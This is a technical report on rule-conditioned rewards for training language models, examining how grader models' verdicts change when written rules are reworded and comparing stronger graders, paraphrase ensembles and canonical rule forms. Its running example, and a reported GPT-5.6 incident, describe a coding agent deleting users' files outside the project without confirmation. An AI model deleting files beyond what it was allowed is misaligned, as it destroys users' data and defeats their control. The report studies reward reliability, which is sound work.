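# Making rule-based rewards stable under rewording: paraphrase ensembles, fine-tuned graders and canonical rule forms

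## How a written rule becomes a reward

A rule-conditioned reward is a training signal for a language model that a second language model computes from written rules. A developer writes down what the first model should and should not do, the second model scores the first model's behaviour against those rules, and training adjusts the first model to raise its score. Developers use such rewards where no simple program can check the answer, such as whether a refusal was judgmental or whether a software agent had permission for what it did. However, rewording a rule can change the score for the same behaviour, and the training process has no way to distinguish that change from one caused by a real difference in behaviour.

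In this report, the rule text is the set of written rules, and a clause is a single rule, with a condition, an obligation or prohibition, and any exceptions. Many papers call the rule text a "rubric" or "policy", but in reinforcement learning "policy" means the model in training. The grader, called the judge in many papers, is the model that reads the rule text and outputs a verdict. The trained model is the one whose behaviour the reward should shape.

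Take a coding agent that works under this clause:

> The agent must not delete files outside the project folder unless the user has confirmed the deletion.

During a task the user writes "go ahead and tidy up", and the agent deletes log files in a folder next to the project folder. Whoever wrote the clause meant that the user must confirm the particular deletion, and the user never mentioned that folder, so the correct verdict is a violation. Cases like this do occur. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the later GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox.

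### From rule text to model update

The trained model attempts the task, and the training system records the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. If the agent's final message left out the deleted logs, grading only that message would miss them. For this reason, *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, grades complete trajectories. It grades them on helpfulness and on the safety of the tool use, the tool arguments and the response.

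A program then puts the rule text and the trajectory into a prompt for the grader, which may return a label, a score or a probability. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which OpenAI researchers broke their rules for chatbot refusals into yes-or-no propositions such as "the response contains a short apology". The grader judged each proposition, and the researchers used the probability it gave to the word "yes" as the strength of the verdict. They added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a conventional reward model trained on people's preferences for helpful answers. They used explicit rules partly because human annotators with loose instructions fall back on their own habits. Some had favoured replies that gave a US hotline number to people at risk of self-harm, even though the number is no use in other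 regions.

To turn several verdicts into one number, the standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, is a normalised weighted sum:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the behaviour in clause $i$ occurred and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the clause's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. Suppose the rule text gives weight 3 to finishing the task, 1 to telling the user what changed, and −2 to a forbidden deletion. An agent finishes the task and reports its changes, but deletes the logs. With correct verdicts, its reward is (3 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. If the grader misses the violation, the reward is 1.0. The formula also lets clauses compensate for one another, so even with correct verdicts this agent scores higher than one that reported honestly and deleted nothing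 but failed the task, which would get 0.25.

Reinforcement learning compares the rewards for different attempts at the same task. The model being trained produces several attempts, or trajectories, which differ because it samples its words partly at random. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text in better-rewarded trajectories slightly more probable and the text in worse-rewarded ones slightly less, and it repeats this over many tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents this way. A grader gives each trajectory one reward, and the algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. The update excludes tool outputs, so it reinforces only text the model wrote.

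The algorithm never receives the rule text. In the example, an agent that asked before deleting would earn 1.0, and the agent that did not ask should earn 0.5. With those scores, the update favours asking. If the grader misses the violation, both agents earn 1.0 and this comparison gives the model no training signal about permission.

### One clause per call, or all of them together

Most rule texts contain many clauses, and a developer has to decide how many to put in one grading prompt. In separate grading, each clause gets its own call. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls combining these independent verdicts by formula "explicit aggregation", and *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such a reward, with one grader query per criterion. In joint grading, a single prompt contains the whole rule text. In *Rubric-Grounded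 RL* (2026), for example, the grader receives a numbered list of criteria with their weights and returns a score for each. *Rubrics as Rewards* also examines a version in which the grader weighs the criteria itself and returns one overall score. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, with a limit of four criteria per call.

Joint grading needs fewer calls than grading each clause separately, but the verdict on one clause can then depend on the other clauses graded with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this effect outside any training run, on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as grader, 88.7% of verdicts were the same under joint and separate grading, but only 36% of conversations kept all their verdicts. These figures are compatible,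 because if each conversation had ten verdicts and each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, about 30% of conversations would keep all ten. Random variation between runs explains few of the changes, since the graders' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the evaluation with other random seeds.

Grading each clause separately removes this interference but loses context. Suppose the rule text also included the clause "A general instruction to clean up does not count as confirmation." That clause settles the case of the deleted logs, but a grader given only the deletion clause would not have it. A developer who splits the rule text has to copy such definitions into every clause that relies on them.

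### Rewording a rule without changing it

Graders receive the same rule in many wordings, because developers revise their rule texts and different developers phrase the same requirement differently. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow confirmation policies that developers supply in their instructions to the model. A grader that checked compliance with those policies would receive many phrasings of one requirement.

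An equivalent rewrite changes wording or order and preserves what the rule requires, permits and excepts. Two equivalent rewrites of the deletion clause are:

- "Files outside the project folder must not be deleted by the agent unless the deletion has been confirmed by the user." (passive voice)
- "Unless the user has confirmed the deletion, the agent must not delete files outside the project folder." (exception first)

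Another edit looks just as slight but changes the rule: "The agent should avoid deleting files outside the project folder unless the user has confirmed the deletion." "Should avoid" turns the prohibition into something closer to advice, so a grader that excuses the deleted logs under this wording may well be right. But a grader that flags them under the original and excuses them under the passive version has got at least one of those verdicts wrong.

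Deciding whether a reworded rule still means the same thing takes some care. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested graders on recorded agent trajectories, not in training. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the rule (must, should or may), the behaviour it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify the action, what to decide when the facts are uncertain, and how serious an act must be before it counts. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six unchanged. Equivalence can still be disputed, as in one of their worked examples, which changes "verified authorization" to share private information into "confirmed consent". A lawyer might object that an employer can authorise some things to which only the person concerned can consent.

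### Four sources of a wrong verdict

If the grader passes the agent that deleted the logs, the cause may be repeat noise, which means the grader gives different verdicts on the same prompt. Three runs might return violation, violation, pass. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero does not eliminate repeat noise. Weng and colleagues found that reruns at that setting still disagreed in 0.7% of comparisons for the most consistent grader and 6.8% for the least consistent.

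A wording effect persists when the prompt is run again. The grader flags the deletion under the original clause but repeatedly passes it when the exception comes first, perhaps because the exception is then more prominent and "go ahead" looks enough like a confirmation.

A clause-order effect occurs when moving a clause within a prompt changes the verdict, for example when the deletion clause moves from second place to ninth with its wording unchanged. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) tested six open-weight graders on stories and news summaries, again only as evaluators, and found that the order of the criteria shifts the scores. When they shuffled the list of possible scores for a single criterion, some graders favoured the options at the top and others those at the bottom, so no single correction would suit every grader.

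Shared error is the part of a grader's error that stays the same under all wordings. A grader that always takes "go ahead and tidy up" for confirmation will pass the deletion however the clause is phrased, and no stability test will catch the mistake. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) note that a grader can get a perfect stability score on *JudgeSense*, their benchmark of how graders respond to reworded instructions, while being wrong on every item, as long as it is wrong in the same way under both phrasings.

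When the grader returns a probability, these parts add up to its total error. Suppose the correct answer is 1.0, meaning a certain violation, and the clause is graded alone, so clause order has no effect. The grader averages 0.7 over all equivalent wordings and many reruns, which is a shared error of 0.3. The exception-first wording averages 0.5, so its wording effect is another 0.2. One run of that wording returns 0.45, and the last 0.05 is repeat noise. Averaging over wordings and reruns can bring the score from 0.45 back to 0.7, but it can't remove the shared error of 0.3.

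### Excess flip rate and kappa

A raw count of changed verdicts mixes wording effects with repeat noise. The excess flip rate separates them:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{verdict changes under an equivalent rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on an identical rerun})$$

Suppose a grader judges 200 trajectories under the original clause and again under the passive version, and 18 verdicts (9%) differ. If two runs under the original clause differ on 10 trajectories (5%), the excess flip rate is 4 percentage points.

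The subtraction can mislead when a grader is very noisy, because rewording can then lower its already low agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the same difference with the sign reversed. They discarded a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting had lowered the grader's agreement with itself to 0.864 and hidden the whole wording effect. They now don't interpret any result where that agreement is below 0.90.

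Raw agreement has another weakness, which shows up when one verdict is much more common than the other. A grader that passes nearly everything will agree with itself across wordings almost by default. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Let a grader flag 10 of 100 trajectories under each of two wordings, with only 5 flagged both times. The verdicts match on 90 trajectories, which sounds good. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, however, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Had the grader flagged half the trajectories under each wording, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. This matters for rules like the deletion clause, where violations may be rare and the few flagged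 cases carry most of the information.

As Weng and colleagues point out, kappa does not subtract repeat noise, so it complements the excess flip rate but cannot replace it. When computed between two wordings, neither measure detects errors that the grader makes under both. Kappa between the grader's verdicts and reliable human labels can reveal those errors.

### Four responses

Developers can respond in four main ways to verdicts that change when a rule is reworded. They can use a stronger prompted grader, a more capable general model that works from instructions alone, hoping that its verdicts depend less on phrasing. They can build a paraphrase ensemble, which computes one reward from the verdicts under several equivalent wordings of the rules, often with the clauses in different orders. They can fine-tune a grader to apply whatever rules it is given. Or they can rewrite the rules once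 into a canonical form, a fixed structure such as a checklist, a set of yes-or-no propositions or a logic program, and use that form in every grading call.

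## How far verdicts move when a rule is reworded, and whether a stronger grader is enough

For most graders tested, rewording a rule without altering its meaning changes a few more verdicts per hundred than rerunning the original wording does. The number varies a lot with the grader, the kind of rewrite and the rule text, and the only frontier model in the most careful test showed no effect. In all of these studies, researchers had graders judge fixed material and did not train a model on the verdicts.

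### Rewording six safety criteria

Weng and colleagues ran the most careful test. They took 500 recorded agent trajectories from two public benchmarks of agent safety with human labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. A grader read each trajectory together with a rule text of six criteria and answered "safe" or "unsafe". The criteria cover illegal activity, fraud, instructions that enable harm, sharing user data without authorisation, failing to refuse clearly unethical requests, and consequential actions that the user did not verify. The agent that deleted the log files would fall under the last criterion.

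ASSEBench has two human labels for each trajectory, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The researchers called a case clear if the two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. Only about a tenth of the benchmark is ambiguous, so they oversampled those cases to get 150 of each kind.

A separate model, GPT-5.4-thinking, then rewrote the rule text in five ways. Three of the rewrites should preserve its meaning: changing the sentence structure, swapping in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and moving exceptions out of their clauses to the front. The other two were meant to shift the meaning slightly. One weakens "must not" to "should avoid", and the other describes safe conduct before unsafe conduct. Three annotators checked the rewrites on the six points of equivalence. Of the rewrites that should preserve meaning, all three annotators passed 97% at the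 first attempt, and the model redid the rest until they passed. The annotators also found no change of meaning in 30% of the rewrites that should have had one, so the two groups are less distinct than intended.

Each grader judged every trajectory eight times at temperature zero, three times with the original text and once with each rewrite. The three identical runs measure repeat noise, which is how often verdicts flip when the wording stays the same. The table lists this noise beside the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate under rewording minus the noise, in percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, is the only frontier model. The other four are small, cheap models of the kind developers use for automated grading.

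| Grader | Trajectories | Repeat noise | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

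Some verdict changes are repeat noise, which occurs even when the prompt is identical. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each rewrite, which would make it look like one of the least stable graders, but it changed nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same. Claude-Haiku-4.5 almost never changed its verdict on an identical prompt, so nearly all of its flips came from the wording.

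For Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of any rewording. Weng and colleagues report DeepSeek's 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 14.6) as the peak. Their results also include a higher value, 10.4 points for Gemini-3-Flash under changed sentence structure, but it is less reliable. Gemini often returned malformed output that the researchers' program could not read, and if every unreadable verdict counts as a flip, its pooled rate rises from 7.6 to 26.6 points. When the researchers later collected new verdicts, Gemini's sentence-structure effect was only 2.1 points, though they note that the companies serving these models may have changed them in the meantime. DeepSeek's exception effect was 9.5 points in the same rerun, so it looks real.

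Moving an exception to the start of a rule could change a grader's verdict. In Weng and colleagues' worked example, the original clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation. The rewrite first says that such sharing is acceptable once the agent has verified authorisation, then calls sharing without it a violation. The annotators accepted this kind of rewrite as equivalent, but it opens with an explicit permission where the original had only a prohibition, and a grader could weigh that permission against some other clause. Weng and colleagues concede that the move can make one obligation stand out more, but argue that it should not affect the verdict because nothing in the rule text gives earlier sentences priority.

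One of their recorded cases is hard to excuse this way. An agent had republished copyrighted public-health material, and the human label was "safe" under both standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed in all three identical runs and when the rules were in the passive voice. But it flagged the agent for acting without authorisation when the rules used synonyms or put the exceptions first.

### Do the graders react to real changes?

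A grader that ignored the rule text would show no excess flips. This is plausible, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a grader that reversed its verdict in at most a third of cases when a criterion was turned into its opposite. Weng and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 200 ASSEBench trajectories per grader. They wrote a strict version of the rule text, which uses absolute language and tells the grader to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and a lenient version, which covers the same six categories but favours "safe" in borderline cases.

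Switching from strict to lenient rules changed 32% of verdicts for Claude-Haiku-4.5, 35% for Gemini-3-Flash, 59% for GPT-5.6-sol, 61.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 changes across the five graders, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the graders do respond to what the rules say.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the smaller graders react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". That is an overstatement, because the weakest response to the lenient text (32%) is more than three times the largest effect of moving an exception. But the strict and lenient texts differ obviously, including in an explicit default verdict. Small deliberate changes of meaning are a fairer comparison, and they give the claim more support. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" moved DeepSeek's verdicts no more than a rerun did (−2.5 points), while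 moving an exception shifted them by 9.1 points. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the figures were 4.9 and 6.4.

A change in the right direction can also be too large. The four smaller graders changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on the clear cases, where human labellers gave the same answer under a strict standard and a lenient one. The labellers did not use these exact rule texts, so not every change is an error, but it's hard to believe most are correct.

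### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested many more graders, 25 in all, on a simpler kind of rewording. Their benchmark has 880 human-labelled items from existing collections, across four tasks. They reworded only the instruction to give a verdict, so that "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" The prompts had no rule text with clauses and exceptions. Graders judged each item under two wordings, with repeated runs. The study's measure is the excess flip rate with the sign reversed, so −0.10 means that rewording lowered agreement by ten percentage points beyond repeat noise.

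| Task | Form of the answer | Change in agreement | Reliably larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Judge whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better response | A or B | −0.045 | Not established |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 | Not established |

The last column depends on whether graders from the same vendor count as independent evidence. Seven of the 25 graders come from a single vendor, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may also share a sensitivity to wording. If each grader counts as independent, all four effects exceed 0.02, the smallest loss that the researchers treat as practically meaningful. When they grouped the graders by vendor, the uncertainty grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 and only coherence and factual accuracy still passed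 that threshold, though all four effects remained distinguishable from zero. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the first grader's results, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing one fixed in advance.

Much of the large coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which gives the grader more neighbouring ratings to shift between. When the researchers collapsed the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074, not far above the loss on factual accuracy. This is an argument for using yes-or-no verdicts on each clause, rather than graded scores, in a rule-conditioned reward. But a yes-or-no verdict can hide a change, because a grader can become less sure of its "yes" and still answer "yes".

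The evidence that the paired wordings are equivalent is weaker here than in the study of safety criteria. A program checked that both instructions in a pair call for the same set of answers in the same direction, but no independent person judged whether they mean the same thing. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, the question in one template was whether a response contained errors, while in the others it was whether the response was accurate. A grader that answered both questions correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. The researchers noticed this fault in the test because almost every grader had the same apparent flip rate. Certification by several annotators is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

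### The case for one good text and a stronger grader

The simplest remedy is to write the rules carefully once and give them to the best model available. The main evidence for this is GPT-5.6-sol, whose verdicts changed no more often under any of the three equivalent rewrites than on an identical rerun. When the rules became more lenient, its verdicts shifted strongly and always in the right direction. If wording has no effect on a grader, averaging over paraphrases can help only by adding more calls, and a developer could get the same benefit by running the same prompt several times.

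Some repeated calls might still be worthwhile, because repeat noise does not disappear in stronger graders. GPT-5.6-sol's repeated verdicts differed in 6.3% of comparisons, about nine times the rate for Claude-Haiku-4.5. This noise is easy to miss in summary figures. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with an identical setup at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. This matters little for a leaderboard, where the changes largely cancel out, but reinforcement learning uses each verdict separately.

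One can also argue that paraphrases are a distraction and that the effort should go into finding one wording that works. A developer normally keeps one rule text for a whole training run, so any effect of the wording is a fixed bias, the same for every trajectory of a given kind. The developer can look for this bias by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels, then edit the text where they disagree.

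I think this argument is strong for a developer with a single, settled rule text and good labels. It is weaker where customers supply their own rules, since nobody can validate every wording in advance. Labels are also a limited test. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) presents compliance graders whose verdicts were often accurate but changed little when the rule changed. Such a grader could pass a check against labels and then give outdated verdicts after the rule was amended.

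Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve differently worded templates for each benchmark. Conventional scoring looks for an exact answer string or compares the probabilities of the answer options, and can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. With this scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model compared the answers with the reference answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On mathematics problems, a carefully built conventional scorer was about as stable as the language model.

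This is good evidence that a language model can be a steadier scorer than a rigid program. However, the grader in that study was always given the correct answer, and the researchers reworded the questions to the tested models, not the grader's instructions, so the study doesn't show how the grader would respond to a reworded rule. Some sensitivity to wording also remained. When people marked a sample of the answers, 73% of questions had the same result under all twelve templates.

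The criticism applies to part of the evidence on graders. The gap between 7.6 and 26.6 points for Gemini-3-Flash comes from how one scores unreadable output. A developer could not avoid it by switching on a fixed answer format, because Weng and colleagues found that this model accepts the setting but still returns ordinary prose. But the criticism does not explain the other flips, because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" leaves very little for a program to misread.

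### How much is 31% of the flips?

Weng and colleagues do not think GPT-5.6-sol solves the problem. They rate it "Fragile" because 31% of its flips on ASSEBench occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites, where they see no excuse for a changed verdict. The share was 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini-3-Flash, 31% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They call this range an upper bound, because moving an exception might legitimately change the emphasis. Without the moved exceptions, the range is 15% to 34%.

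These percentages are shares of all flips, including those that would have happened if the grader had been rerun with the same wording. The sampling plan for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gives 100 clear and 50 ambiguous trajectories from ASSEBench. With five rewrites of the rule, there are 750 comparisons. In 300 of them (100 clear trajectories times three equivalent rewrites), neither ambiguity nor a change in the rule's meaning can explain a flip. If flips were spread evenly by chance, about 40% would fall in this group, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6-sol.

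The number of flips on clear cases is also small. Adding the repeat noise back to the excess flip rates gives total flip rates between 4.8% and 7.5% for the five rewrites, or about 46 flips in 750 comparisons if ASSEBench is typical of the whole sample. About 14 of those flips (31%) would be on clear cases. That is just under 5% of the 300 clear-case comparisons, which is less than the 6.3% flip rate in identical reruns. Repeat noise may well be lower on clear cases than on ambiguous ones, so a few of the 14 could be real wording effects, but the 31% is not evidence of a large effect.

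The "Fragile" rating inherits this weakness. The researchers compute a score as

$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,(0.4\,e + 0.3\,d + 0.3\,u)\bigr)$$

where $e$ is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites (zero if negative), $d$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the wrong direction, and $u$ is the share of flips on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. For GPT-5.6-sol both $e$ and $d$ are zero, so its 0.54 comes entirely from $u$. GPT-5.4-mini, which did have some excess flips, gets 0.70. A grader that flipped only once in the entire test, on a clear case, would get zero.

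The excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which is available for the smaller graders, is a better measure because it subtracts repeat noise. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 6.5 for Gemini-3-Flash. All four rates were significantly above zero, so rewording does change these graders' verdicts on cases that human labellers found easy.

### Other rule texts and longer ones

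A more serious problem with relying on a stronger grader is that GPT-5.6-sol's result comes from one rule text and 200 trajectories. For the two other graders with samples of that size, the confidence intervals for a single kind of rewrite were 5 to 11 points wide, so a real effect of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

A grader's stability under rewording also depends on the original rule text. Weng and colleagues wrote a second text based on ASSEBench's own risk categories, had 750 new rewrites certified in the same way, and ran the four smaller graders on 150 trajectories. GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest pooled excess flip rate of the four, 1.1 points, to the highest, 6.1, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 3.6 to 0.5. A developer who chose GPT-5.4-mini for its stability on the first text would therefore have had the least stable of the four on the second. The comparison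 did not include GPT-5.6-sol, whose clean result on the first text could be just as specific to that text.

Larger models are not always less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. On factual accuracy, the loss from rewording was 0.060 with 8 billion parameters, 0.042 with 14 billion and 0.044 with 32 billion. On relevance it was 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the middle model did best. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180 on coherence and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.206, but the comparison is loose because Opus ran at its default temperature. Newer models sometimes did much better. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 on coherence, while an older Gemini Flash lost 0.298. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable of the 16 graders with usable results on all four tasks.

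With each step up in size, the Qwen3 graders gave the same verdict under two wordings more often on all four tasks. On factual accuracy, agreement rose from 85% to 89% to 95%. This measure counts disagreements from any cause. The largest model had less repeat noise and fewer unreadable answers, so its total instability fell even though its sensitivity to wording did not. Both total instability and the excess flip rate matter for a steady reward.

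The other open question is length, because six criteria make a short rule text and a company's real rules may contain hundreds of clauses. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models as graders on longer texts, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. At the first level, the rule texts averaged 16 independent rules. The second level added exceptions and conditional requirements and averaged 29 rules. The third expressed the same kinds of rules in an invented vocabulary and averaged 33. The grader had to name every violated rule, usually five to seven. GPT-5.5 got the whole list exactly right in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

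Exact lists are a harsh measure because one misjudged rule makes the whole list wrong. A grader that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get 52% of the lists right with 16 rules and 31% with 29, close to GPT-5.5's scores at the first two levels. With 33 rules it would still get 26%, so the fall to 12.9% at the third level is too large for the extra length to explain and probably comes from the unfamiliar vocabulary. The third level introduced new concepts as well as new words, so this was not a test of equivalent rewrites, but the result suggests that even a frontier grader relies on familiar phrasing when it applies a rule.

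At the second level, exceptions caused most of the errors for most models. A common mistake was to focus on a phrase that resembled an exception's condition and overlook the context that ruled it out. For example, a grader could read "go ahead and tidy up" as confirmation of a particular deletion. The smaller graders were also most sensitive to rewording when exceptions were involved. More computation helped. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high increased a more forgiving matching score by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third. Judging one rule at a time, with its related rules alongside, raised the share of exactly correct lists at the second level from 35.3% to 51.5%, but did not help at the first or third.

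Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under one wording, and Weng and colleagues measured stability on short texts. Neither group tested a frontier grader on equivalent rewrites of a long rule text with many exceptions, where developers most need an answer. Such a test would be expensive because annotators have more work to do on longer texts. Until someone runs it, a developer with long rules could at least move the exceptions around in their own text, have people check that the meaning is unchanged, and compare how many verdicts change with how many change when the original text is simply rerun.

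## Averaging verdicts over paraphrases and clause orders

A developer can build a paraphrase ensemble around any grader without training a model or finding the best wording. The ensemble cannot remove errors that the grader makes under every wording, so its usefulness depends on how much the grader's mistakes differ between wordings.

### Building the ensemble

The developer first needs the rewrites, which a language model can produce. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each grading prompt.

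Each rewrite then has to pass a check that it means the same as the original. Automatic similarity scores are poor at this. The variants in that study averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, but the score did not predict which variants would lead to the same verdicts (correlation −0.11). A rewrite that changed "must not" to "should avoid" would probably score just as high. Human annotators, like those in the study by Weng and colleagues, can catch such a change. If they miss it, the ensemble averages verdicts on a different rule into the reward for every trajectory.

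Clause order matters only when clauses are graded together, and for agents, grading them separately may be better anyway. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared graders with human labels on research reports and coding trajectories in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Once a call contained four or five criteria, every grader they tried lost accuracy on the coding trajectories, often by ten points or more.

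If the clauses must share a prompt, the developer can shuffle them for each call or use a Latin square, a set of orders in which every clause occupies every position exactly once. With five clauses, the orders are 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234. Rotation keeps neighbours together, so clause 2 comes right after clause 1 in four of the five orders. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with lists of possible scores and added the five reversed rotations, so that each score appeared twice in every position over ten calls. A full square needs one call per clause, which is too many for a long rule text. A developer with 20 clauses and five calls can instead rotate the list by four places each time, so that every clause appears once in each fifth of the list. A clause that refers to "the previous rule" has to move with that rule or name it.

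Varying both wording and clause order need not multiply the number of calls, because each wording can be paired with its own order. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out whether four calls are better used on four wordings or on two wordings in two orders each. They studied the order of two candidate answers, but the algebra is the same for two clause orders. Four wordings give a steadier result if the wording effect is larger than the interaction, which is the extent to which the order effect depends on the wording. In the ten settings they tested, the choice changed accuracy by less than two points.

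The grader judges the trajectory once per wording, in separate calls so that its earlier verdicts cannot influence the later ones. All attempts at the same task should be judged with the same set of wordings. Otherwise one attempt may score higher than another only because its wordings were more lenient.

Finally, the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose the grader flags the deleted log files under four of the five wordings of the deletion clause and passes them under the fifth, which puts the exception first. The mean is 0.8 and the majority verdict is 1, a violation. With the weights from the earlier example (3 for finishing, 1 for reporting, −2 for the deletion), the agent's reward is 0.6 under the mean and 0.5 under the majority. It would have been 1.0 under the exception-first wording alone. A consensus rule returns a verdict only if enough wordings agree, so one that required unanimity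 would abstain here. A developer who uses a consensus rule also has to decide how to handle abstentions, for example by leaving the clause out of the reward or sending the case to a stronger grader.

### Shared error sets a floor

Let $e_k$ be the grader's error under wording $k$, the difference between its score and the correct one. Across trajectories, suppose each error has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the average of $K$ errors has $K$ terms for the single errors and $K(K-1)$ terms for the pairs:

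$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2}{K^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)r)}{K}$$

As $K$ grows, this falls towards $r s^2$, the variance of the shared error. With $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for one wording, 0.163 for three and 0.155 for five, and it approaches 0.141 as more are added. Five wordings achieve about three quarters of the possible reduction. The formula leaves out constant bias, such as equal leniency on every trajectory, which averaging does not reduce.

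The correlation decides how much an ensemble is worth, and a developer can estimate it. If a yes-or-no grader is wrong on a share $q$ of trajectories under each wording, and two wordings disagree on a share $d$, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{2q(1-q)}$$

Peng and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria) of 85% for Claude Opus 4.7 on coding trajectories, so an error rate of 15% is realistic for a good grader. If rewording changed 8% of its verdicts, $r$ would be about 0.69. Averaging over $K$ wordings reduces the variance as much as averaging $K/(1 + (K-1)r)$ independent verdicts, so five wordings would reduce it only as much as 1.3 independent verdicts.

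*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine different models on 1,000 classification items had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. Several wordings given to one model probably share more errors than different models do, so the correlation for a paraphrase ensemble is likely higher than 0.39.

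### Clear cases and close ones

Majority voting makes the result much steadier when the grader already strongly favors one verdict. Suppose the grader answers "violation" for a given trajectory with probability 0.9 under a randomly chosen wording. At least three of five independent wordings will give "violation" with probability 0.991. Two developers with separate five-wording ensembles would reach different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.991 × 0.009, or about 2%. With one wording each, they would disagree 18% of the time.

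| Chance of "violation" under one wording | Two single verdicts disagree | Two majority votes of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% |

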